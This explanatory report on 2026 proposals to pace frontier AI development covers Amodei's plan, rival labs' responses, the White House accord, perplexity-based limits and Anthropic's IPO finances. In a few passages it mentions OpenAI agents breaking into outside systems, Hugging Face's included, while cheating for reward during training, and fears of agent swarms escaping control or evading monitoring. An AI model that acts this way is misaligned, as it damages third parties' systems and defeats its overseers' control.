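Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) took a friendlier position but reached a similar conclusion. It warned that the scheme "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a company's decisions. It proposed that companies make specific safety claims for evaluators to try to verify or disprove, and that the results be public. This would at least make it embarrassing for a company to carry on after a claim had failed.

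Anthropic took some steps towards meeting these conditions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. It said evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. That rule matters more than usual in the months around a share sale, when an evaluator with stock would lose money by finding something alarming.

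Puel called the September commitment modest, but the first that an AI laboratory had made unilaterally. Calling it the first is too generous, because Anthropic and others had adopted voluntary safety policies years earlier. "Modest" is about right, because evaluators can observe how fast a company is moving but do not slow it down.

### A speed agreement among companies in democracies

Amodei wanted the limits on "unchecked AI progress" to come with common safety standards. The companies would agree on both, with help from their governments, and the evaluators would provide the means of checking. Anthropic did not promise to observe a limit before others did.

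"Unchecked" is an important qualification, because a company that did enough testing and alignment work between models could arguably say that its progress had been checked, however fast it was. An enforceable agreement would need to define how much work is enough and choose something to measure. Computing power is comparatively easy to count, but companies can find methods that get more capability from the same amount. Test scores measure capability more directly, but companies can tune models to particular tests or hold back results.

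US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, largely regardless of their motives. Rival companies may usually share safety research or adopt a common testing standard. But if they all promised not to release a better product before a certain date, they would look like a cartel. Amodei wrote only that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". Zhang explained that Amodei was asking for legal protection from antitrust action for such cooperation.

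Some opponents of corporate concentration saw the request for an antitrust exemption as the real point of the essay. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's wish for one "a ruse". The critics had reason to be wary, since an agreement to slow down together would roughly freeze the companies' market positions, with Anthropic near the front. A newcomer might also find the shared standards expensive to meet. But if the government set a common speed limit by law, the companies would not have to agree anything with one another and would need no exemption. A company that wanted only the slowdown ought to be content with that. Amodei's November essay moved in this direction by proposing principles for legislation, including speed limits.

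Neither route looked promising in September. According to Zhang, insiders had told the *Financial Times* that significant US government action was very unlikely before the November midterm elections. Trump rejected pacing outright as a gift to China, and on 14 September called the premise a "sick conspiracy", according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). The proposal for evaluators made more progress than the proposal for a limit on the pace of development. By mid-October Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

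### What he said about China

Amodei had tried to answer Trump's objection in advance. Under his proposal, democracies could slow down only by the size of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, even if safety might require more (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). If they slowed by more than their lead, the Chinese projects would overtake them.

Amodei saw two possible dangers in this. Chinese developers might take the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and lose control of their systems. If they kept control, he expected them to be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Shultz quoted him as telling CBS News that he had a "hawkish position on China".

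Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but thought the military argument had gaps. A country can lead in test scores but trail in robots, factories or electricity, and drones need minerals, engineers and supply chains as well as software. Bauschard also worried that an overwhelming American lead might provoke the conflict it was meant to deter, because Chinese leaders could conclude they had to act before the lead became permanent.

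Bauschard also complained that Amodei warned about AI escaping human control and then assumed that China's AI would obey its government. This is not quite fair, because Amodei had covered both possibilities. Bauschard's question about what a lead consists of is a stronger objection. If democracies may slow down by the amount of their lead, someone has to estimate that lead, and two honest experts could differ by a year.

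The size of the lead also limits what an agreement among democracies can achieve by itself. Amodei hoped that slowing down would give alignment research an extra year or two. If American companies were, for illustration, nine months ahead, they could delay by at most nine months before losing their entire lead. To gain two years, they would need China to slow down as well, or would have to slow its developers by other means. Lifland thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and that the American lead was "nowhere near that long".

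In this part of the plan, Amodei called for the United States and other democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, including China, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. A company cannot negotiate a treaty, and Anthropic made no commitments of its own here. When Amodei restated the plan in November, he paired the talks with "holding the line on export controls", the restrictions that limit China's access to advanced chips. He also applauded the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

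Export controls lengthen the American lead, which gives democracies more room to slow down and gives China a reason to negotiate. But they also give China reason to suspect that an agreement to slow down would lock in its disadvantage. Amodei evidently thought the benefits outweighed this risk. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December he was still saying he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

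### Should one company slow down alone?

Amodei's reasons for worry apply to each company separately. If a swarm of Anthropic's agents might escape and do serious damage, Anthropic can make that less likely by taking longer over its own models, whatever OpenAI does. Amodei also demanded that every company behave as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, which suggests that each has its own reason to be careful.

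Amodei's reasons for expecting a slowdown to work depend on every company slowing down. He wanted an extra year or two before models reached "critical levels of capability", but if only Anthropic slows down, another company will reach those levels on the original schedule. For example, if four companies each had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18.5%. If one company eliminated its own risk and the others did not change, that chance would fall to about 14.3%. If all four halved their risk, it would fall further, to about 9.6%. A company that fell behind by being careful might also lose its influence over the others.

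Anthropic had already made this argument in June, when it said that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, brought up the passage again two days after the September essay and doubted that the proposed measures addressed the danger. Amodei said openly that coordinated pacing would let developers do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

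But his rule for China also applies to companies. If democracies can safely slow down by the length of their lead, the leading company can do the same with its lead over the next one, without a more reckless company taking its place. Karpf described Anthropic as the company currently winning the race. If so, Amodei's own reasoning allowed Anthropic to slow down somewhat without waiting for OpenAI, SpaceX or China, but his essay did not commit the company to doing so.

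One possible defence is that the lead may have been too short to be worth giving up, perhaps only weeks. Another is Amodei's belief that a leading company is better placed to move the others towards good practice, although he admitted in November that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic could have tested the first defence by saying how far ahead it thought it was and offering to give up a stated part of that lead. Karpf suggested a different test, whether Amodei was worried enough to delay the share sale, and observed that he was not.

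## How far did Altman and Musk agree?

Amodei needed his competitors to agree to limits on the speed of AI development, and two of them, Altman and Musk, endorsed his essay within hours. Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, while Musk wrote only three words and made no promise. Ten weeks later, OpenAI began to put forward its own plan, and the argument between OpenAI and Anthropic shifted to how to measure the progress they wanted to limit.

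Backing an essay like Amodei's can mean accepting that AI is advancing faster than safety work, supporting his remedies, or committing a company to carry them out, which is the only one of the three that requires much sacrifice.

### What Altman promised

On 12 September, Altman wrote on X, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduced the whole post. Altman added that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. He called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and wrote that "we will do the same", but he gave no date and named no evaluator. He did not mention limits on speed or talks with other governments, so on the first day he endorsed only one of the three proposals.

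A longer statement followed within two days. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman saw two ways AI could go catastrophically wrong. People could lose control of the future to AI, or one person or company could use a very powerful AI to impose a worldview on everyone else. The second danger complicates any slowdown, because limits that bind only some developers could leave one developer far ahead.

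Altman put less weight than Amodei on changing the law. He said that companies could begin to earn the public's confidence without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. This weakens the suspicion that both men mainly wanted permission to form a cartel. But Altman was talking about safety work that each company can do by itself. The legal difficulty is in competitors agreeing to limit how fast they develop AI, and he did not explain how they could do that lawfully.

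Altman's most specific disclosure was that OpenAI now prepared a "safety case" before any large run of reinforcement learning that it expected to make a model meaningfully more capable. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a planned activity is safe enough to go ahead. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's older safety rules had concentrated on the release of finished models, and Altman said the industry needed to pay more attention to what happens during development. The Hugging Face break-in supports his point, since it happened before release. Safety cases also take time to prepare, so they slow development a little even if nobody limits its pace. Their weakness is that OpenAI both writes them and decides whether they are good enough.

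Altman said that pacing meant accepting slower progress than OpenAI could otherwise make, but not stopping. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote. Taken literally, this would require OpenAI to hold back from a dangerous training run even if its competitors went ahead, which is a stronger principle than anything in Amodei's essay. Altman did not say who would decide whether a run was reckless.

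Also in September, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). By the end of the month he had said something in favour of all three parts of Amodei's plan, but he had promised to act only on the evaluators.

### What Musk endorsed

Musk replied "Dario is right", as Ingham reported in *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race* (2026). He did not say which parts of Amodei's essay he thought were right. The essay contained a forecast, a plan for evaluators, a call for industry limits and a policy on China. The safest reading is that Musk agreed with its general diagnosis. He had warned about AI for years, so he had not changed his mind.

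Less than three weeks earlier, Musk had been arguing that his own company needed to build powerful AI before others did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could not make sense of Musk's reason. Musk could hold both positions, since someone may think a race is dangerous and still want to win it. But he had done much the same in 2023, when he signed the pause letter and then launched xAI, so his endorsement is a poor guide to what his company would do.

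Musk appears not to have elaborated on his three words. On 17 September, Grech complained that neither Musk nor Altman had defended pacing since Trump attacked it. That was unfair to Altman, who had already published his longer statement, but it seems to have remained true of Musk. Neither xAI nor SpaceX appears to have promised to slow down, to accept a limit on capabilities or to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

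On 29 September, Musk joined the heads of other AI companies at the White House and signed something more specific, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under this voluntary agreement, companies that train frontier models should have an outside auditor or evaluator check their safety controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists Musk as signing for xAI. The accord is the closest Musk came to a promise, and it covers safety checks but does not call for slower development.

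| Amodei's proposal | Amodei | Altman | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Committed Anthropic at once | Promised that OpenAI would do the same | Called Amodei "right"; later signed up to an outside auditor or evaluator |
| Common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies | Proposed both, but promised no limit before others accepted one | Backed shared standards in September and shared capability limits in November | Signed up to regular meetings on standards; no known support for a specific limit |
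| Agreements between democratic and authoritarian governments | Asked governments to seek them | Asked countries to adopt shared standards | No known statement beyond the endorsement |

### Google, Meta and the White House

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, also replied within a day. He thought the "direction is correct" but the details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). His answer was fuller than Musk's because it separated the aim from the plan, but it did not commit Google to anything. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" for the sake of alignment, Kanchwala reported.

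Meta appears to have made no public reply to the September essay, although its chief scientist had signed the staff letter in July. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed the White House accord. He argued at the White House that people needed to be able to trust AI to do what it was built for, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A company could work toward that trust without slowing development.

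Trump was initially hostile to pacing AI development. On a visit to Ireland, he rejected it and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the concern behind it. On 14 September, he called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Grech reported.

Fifteen days later he was hosting a signing ceremony for AI safety. The accord sets out four layers of control:

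- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not break into outside systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- A committee of independent directors receives reports from everyone involved and sees that the company acts on them.

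The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord overlaps with Amodei's plan more than Trump's language earlier in the month would suggest. It includes outside evaluation, though it apparently does not require employee-like access for evaluators, and it gives competitors an official reason to discuss common standards. The fourth layer partly addresses the objection that evaluators have no power, since independent directors can give orders that an evaluator cannot. But the accord does not limit the speed of development, and a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty.

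The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had dismissed earlier warnings from Anthropic's staff, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. The administration, which had earlier denied that there was a problem, now endorsed voluntary controls, but its position on the pace of AI development had not changed, and on the day of the signing Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI.

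Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company while Altman was presenting new products in San Francisco. During Altman's speech, Basu noted, *The New York Times* published a report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI had warnings but lacked a reason to listen to them. An outside evaluator who can publish would give the company that reason, so the report makes Altman's September promise look more useful but also harder to take on trust.

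### OpenAI's plan for a ceiling

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures showing how well each generation of OpenAI's models predicted text at the end of pretraining. AI companies normally keep such figures secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that publishing them would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but argued that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage. He linked to Amodei's essay when he mentioned those measures. He wanted developers to adopt common limits and not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

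Altman and Brockman turned this into company policy on 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how far superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) may exceed human capabilities. They would loosen the limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to say the same. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

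In September, Amodei had asked for a limit on the rate of progress, whereas Altman and Brockman proposed a ceiling on its level. A rate limit tends to keep the leading company in front, but a ceiling makes it wait while others catch up, so a company like xAI has more to gain from a ceiling. A ceiling could also become a permanent stop for companies that kept the agreement, if nobody ever worked out how to monitor models beyond it. Pachocki seemed to accept this when he told *MIT Technology Review*, in an interview published on 7 December, that "we must establish a stopping point". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quoted the remark.

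So OpenAI's proposal could be stricter than Anthropic's, depending on where the first limit is set. Constantin pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where to set it. They also did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that cheated. They argued that shared rules were necessary to keep cautious laboratories from falling behind, and said OpenAI had already borne "a real competitive cost" from a pause in September. This argument is in tension with Altman's earlier principle that competitive pressure never justifies recklessness. A company that held that principle would refuse to cross a dangerous threshold even without its competitors' agreement, though it would still have good reason to want that agreement.

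### How perplexity works

OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. At each step through a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that might come next. Its score depends on the probabilities it gave to the ones that actually came next.

Suppose a passage has three pieces, and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, so the model typically gave the right answer a probability of 25%. Perplexity is the inverse of that figure, which is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely options. A better model that gave each piece 50% would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

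Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. The loss is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. For a passage of any length, loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct piece.

OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data so that they cannot have memorised the answers. According to The Rupture Brief, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Perplexity therefore fell from roughly 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47%. An improvement that looks small on this scale can accompany an enormous change in what models can do.

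Pachocki supports the measure by arguing that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict text, and that other techniques mostly harness what prediction has already produced. To predict the next line of a program well, a model has to learn a good deal about what the program does. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

Some outside experts liked the idea. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and to base limits on. Another METR employee, speaking personally, thought it was much better than measuring computing power, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same computers. Mowshowitz collected these reactions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity can also be measured before the later stages of training begin, so a company could find out that it had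 reached a limit while the model was still relatively unskilled.

But no point on the score's scale corresponds to human ability, which Altman and Brockman wanted to measure AI against. It is also not known in advance which capabilities will come with a given score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. Negotiators choosing between limits of, say, 0.70 and 0.65 would have to guess how capabilities differed between the two.

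### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

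The first is that loss misses everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses internally. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Approximate loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
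| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, though on a smaller scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz had made a similar point from OpenAI's graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little although they are nearly three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came after pretraining.

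Kaplan also objected that companies could change the number without making a model more or less capable, by arranging training or formatting the test differently. Even honest companies would have trouble comparing scores, because each measures loss on its own private code. Kaplan thought outsiders could compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not the values.

Mowshowitz also raised the problem that a model's average loss depends on how it divides up text. Two models might predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 100 pieces and the other into 80, their average losses are 1.0 and 1.25, so the second wrongly looks worse. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters would fix this fault. An independent body could also test every company's models on a secret text, though the companies would still have to trust it with access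 to their models.

The third objection matters most for safety. Kaplan argued that if companies agreed to limit only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, and "that may be a more dangerous path". A model trained by reward can learn to get the reward by cheating, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in the Hugging Face break-in. A limit on pretraining alone could therefore lead to more of the behaviour that had alarmed Amodei.

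These objections rule out a limit based on perplexity alone, but OpenAI had not quite proposed that. Kaplan described Pachocki's limits as based on "loss and other measurements", and *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, also said perplexity would be part of the basis. OpenAI's safety cases before reinforcement learning runs would also cover some of what loss misses. The two companies were closer than these objections suggest. Both wanted limits tied to how well people can oversee AI, and both were now publishing data that would help their competitors.

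Kaplan wanted to track a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also raised the idea of using evaluators inside the companies, whom Altman and Brockman had left out of their November plan. The speed-up in research is the closest of these to what worried Amodei in September, but it is also the hardest to measure. Anthropic's researchers had acknowledged that difficulty in June when they qualified their own coding figures.

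## What money were the three companies raising?

Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX raised more than $360 billion between March and November 2026 by selling shares. Anthropic and SpaceX listed on the stock market, while OpenAI raised its money privately and postponed its IPO. Anthropic's biggest expense was computing power. By November it had signed contracts worth about $900 billion, mostly for computing, and some require it to pay for capacity even if it slows down and doesn't use it.

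### Anthropic's path to the listing

Anthropic was not short of money when it began the IPO process, having raised $65 billion from private investors in May at a valuation of $965 billion (Fiegerman, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*). In June, PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, estimated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify that price, and would have to keep 40% to 50% of it after the direct costs of serving customers. If it kept less than 35%, PitchBook estimated, the company would be worth 70% to 81% less. So even before the IPO, the valuation depended on several more years of very fast growth.

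The confidential filing followed on 1 June. In its notice, Anthropic (2026) said the offering would depend on market conditions and other factors.

By mid-September some of the plans had leaked. Randall cited reports that Anthropic had chosen Nasdaq and was considering raising up to $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, was discussing an investment of up to $10 billion. People close to the talks called them preliminary. Investors widely expected the shares to start trading in October.

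The listing slipped to November because Anthropic did not publish its prospectus until 26 October. A company that first files confidentially must make the filing public at least 15 days before its roadshow, so Anthropic could not start its roadshow until 10 November, which is when it did. It is unclear why the company did not publish sooner. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, had said the IPO "must be paused" until someone investigated the claims of Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). Nothing suggests that Sacks's demand caused the delay.

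The later date did let investors see Anthropic's third-quarter results. Some people accused the company of hiding them, because the first public version of the prospectus only covered results through June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the accusation was unfair, since the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier. He expected the results in the next amendment, and Anthropic included them on 2 November.

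### Why reports gave different sums

News reports in the autumn put the offering at anywhere from under $60 billion to more than $100 billion. Rijo (2026) explained in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the first official figure, $1 billion, was a placeholder Anthropic used to calculate its registration fee. Reuters then reported on a document for banks that listed about 867 million shares at $70 to $80 each, or up to $69 billion. Anthropic said those details were inaccurate.

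The filing of 10 November explains most of the remaining differences. Anthropic offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, worth between $57.8 billion and $64.4 billion in total. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners had also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares outside the IPO, at the IPO price and provided that the IPO went ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets IPO Terms for $64.35 Billion Gross Offering* (2026). The underwriters also had an option to buy more shares within 30 days, a common arrangement that helps banks meet extra demand and steady the price.

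The final terms changed the IPO and the option but not the size of the private sale. The sums below are calculated from the share numbers that EconoTimes and Anthropic give, and are rounded to the nearest $0.1 billion.

| Part of the sale | At $78, the top of the first range | At $83, the final price |
|---|---|---|
| New shares from Anthropic | $62.5 billion | $79.4 billion |
| Shares from existing holders | $1.8 billion | $2.0 billion |
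| **IPO total** | **$64.4 billion** | **$81.3 billion** |
| Underwriters' option, if used in full | $9.7 billion | $12.2 billion |
| Private sale to technology companies | $26.0 billion | $26.0 billion |
| **Everything together** | **$100.0 billion** | **$119.5 billion** |

The $100 billion discussed in September was therefore close to the actual total if it covered every part of the sale. The record IPO figure of $81.3 billion excludes the private sale and includes about $2 billion that went to existing shareholders instead of Anthropic. Anthropic itself received about $105 billion, before fees and excluding the option.

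Reported valuations differ for a similar reason. The prospectus assumed 13.1 billion shares after the sale, which would be worth about $1.02 trillion at $78 each. Reuters gave a figure of up to $1.4 trillion, which, according to EconoTimes, also counts shares that Anthropic might have to issue later, for example to staff who hold options. At the final price, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion, while the narrower count gives about $1.1 trillion. Private funding rounds usually use the broader count, so $1.5 trillion is the better figure to compare with May's $965 billion. By that measure, Anthropic's value rose by about 55% in six months but stayed well below the $2 trillion mentioned in September.

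### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX's IPO in June raised about $75 billion. The underwriters' option would have brought the total to $86.25 billion, the figure given in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The preview also gives SpaceX's valuation at the offer price as $1.765 trillion. *Anthropic's $1.4 trillion IPO* (Rogers, 2026) reports that SpaceX was worth more than $2 trillion by the end of its first day of trading.

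SpaceX sold those shares four months after taking on xAI and its debts. Anthropic has since become a large customer of the AI business. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that between May and October, Anthropic made deals for up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX's computing power through 2029. That is more than SpaceX raised in its IPO.

These deals give Musk a financial interest in Anthropic's growth. If Anthropic slowed down enough to need less computing power, SpaceX could lose a good deal of income. So Musk had more at stake in September than a competitor with no such contracts, although his three-word endorsement did little to put that income at risk.

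PitchBook reported that OpenAI had also filed confidentially for an IPO by 9 June. InvestmentNews warned readers at the time not to expect the shares to start trading soon. In September Altman said an IPO now would be "ill-advised", which put it off until at least 2027. Randall reported the remark alongside Altman's view that AI companies should pace development to give society time to adapt, and took both as signs that safety concerns were starting to change business plans. That may be right, but it was Randall who connected pacing to the postponement, and "ill-advised", the only word quoted from Altman about the IPO, could also reflect ordinary financial caution.

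OpenAI could afford to wait. It had raised $122 billion from private investors in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Waiting also let it see how investors judged Anthropic first. PitchBook expected the profit margin in Anthropic's prospectus to become the benchmark for pricing OpenAI's shares, and thought bad news in either company's filing would hurt the other.

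Staying private also lets OpenAI keep its contracts out of public view. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, because the company has no public filing of its own. This doesn't show that Altman had a hidden motive, but OpenAI lost little in the short run by postponing, so the postponement is weak evidence that he was willing to give up money for safety. Postponing a share sale also does not by itself slow AI development.

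### Anthropic's revenue and losses

Anthropic's revenue was $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about fourteen times as much as a year earlier, and $16.96 billion in the third quarter. Some reports gave higher figures because they used the annualised run rate, which projects revenue from a recent short period over a whole year. Randall put the run rate at more than $65 billion by the end of July.

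But revenue growth slowed from about 145% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's models had done poorly for a while compared with its competitors', and noted that OpenAI's Astra model was impressive. Some also claimed that customers use less AI in the summer. If Mowshowitz is right about the models, the third quarter is an early sign of what Anthropic might lose by falling behind. Even so, with revenue growing by 47% in three months, Anthropic has some room to grow more slowly.

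Anthropic reported net losses of $66.3 billion in the second quarter and $23.3 billion in the third. Nearly all of the third-quarter loss, $21.9 billion, came from changes in the value of notes and similar agreements that investors can turn into shares, rather than from operations. Such losses grow when investors think the company is worth more. For example, if an investor lends a company $1 billion and receives a right to shares that later become worth $3 billion, the company may have to record a $2 billion loss, even though it has paid nobody.

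Anthropic's operating result, which leaves out these changes, was a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) says Anthropic blamed extra short-term computing costs and accounting charges that did not immediately use cash. Mowshowitz calculated that the business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

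Much of the change in Anthropic's finances came from a fall in computing costs relative to revenue. In the first half of 2025 the company spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). A year later it spent 55% of its revenue. Anthropic had committed to much of the capacity in advance, so its bills rose more slowly than its sales. In the third quarter the share rose to 58%, as computing costs increased by 77% to $9.86 billion.

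Only part of this spending goes to serving customers. Answering their requests cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Zinner's percentage implies total computing costs of about $9 billion, so Anthropic probably spent most of the rest on developing models, which is the spending a slowdown would affect first.

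### What the compute commitments cover

A compute commitment is a contract to buy computing capacity over future years. In September, Randall quoted a total of $517 billion for Anthropic, and by November the figure in most reports was $895.4 billion. The two totals cover different things, so the $378 billion difference is not simply new contracts.

| Reported total | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
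| $517 billion | September | Deals that Anthropic agreed in the 11 months through August, for 14.8 gigawatts of capacity |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion of agreements, plus an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for extra capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | 26 October | At least $475 billion of cloud computing, plus deals to lease chips |
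| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, including leases that have not started |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same kinds of obligation, updated |

The first total comes from The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, the next two from Forlini and Kahn, and the last two from Anthropic's amended filings. The November totals are the most complete for signed contracts, but they leave out agreements without a fixed value. Anthropic estimated that those agreements would cost another $150 billion to $175 billion, which would bring the total above $1 trillion.

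But some of the increase was new. Forlini reports that around 30 September Anthropic began signing leases for what it calls Anthropic Direct, a plan to rely less on cloud companies by running its own data centres. Partners will provide the buildings and power, and Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Anthropic also kept making deals with SpaceX into October. So it was still adding to its future computing capacity in the weeks after Amodei called for slower AI development.

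These contracts are compatible with the pacing Amodei described, since he never proposed to stop training models and Anthropic also needs computing capacity to serve its customers. But Anthropic was evidently not planning for a slowdown that would greatly reduce the capacity it needed.

The total is also spread over almost twenty years. Of the $900.9 billion, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. Much of the capacity does not exist yet, and Anthropic will pay for it only as suppliers deliver it.

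The prospectus lists computing and infrastructure among the uses for the IPO money, along with hiring, operating costs and working capital (money for day-to-day business). *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic already had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. That was nearly twice what it owed for the next year, so it could have covered that year without the IPO. The new money matters more for the larger bills that follow.

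### Which payments would a slowdown reduce?

The firmest commitments are minimum payments to three cloud companies, which come to $276.2 billion, or about 31% of the total on 2 November. Sean gives these terms:

| Supplier | Minimum | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |

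Anthropic owes these sums even if it does not use the capacity. For example, if it bought only $90 billion of computing from Amazon over the whole contract, it would still have to pay the remaining $20 billion. It can leave any of these contracts if the supplier seriously breaches the terms and does not fix the breach. It can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. AIStockWire, which also counts contracts with other suppliers, classifies $441.7 billion as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable.

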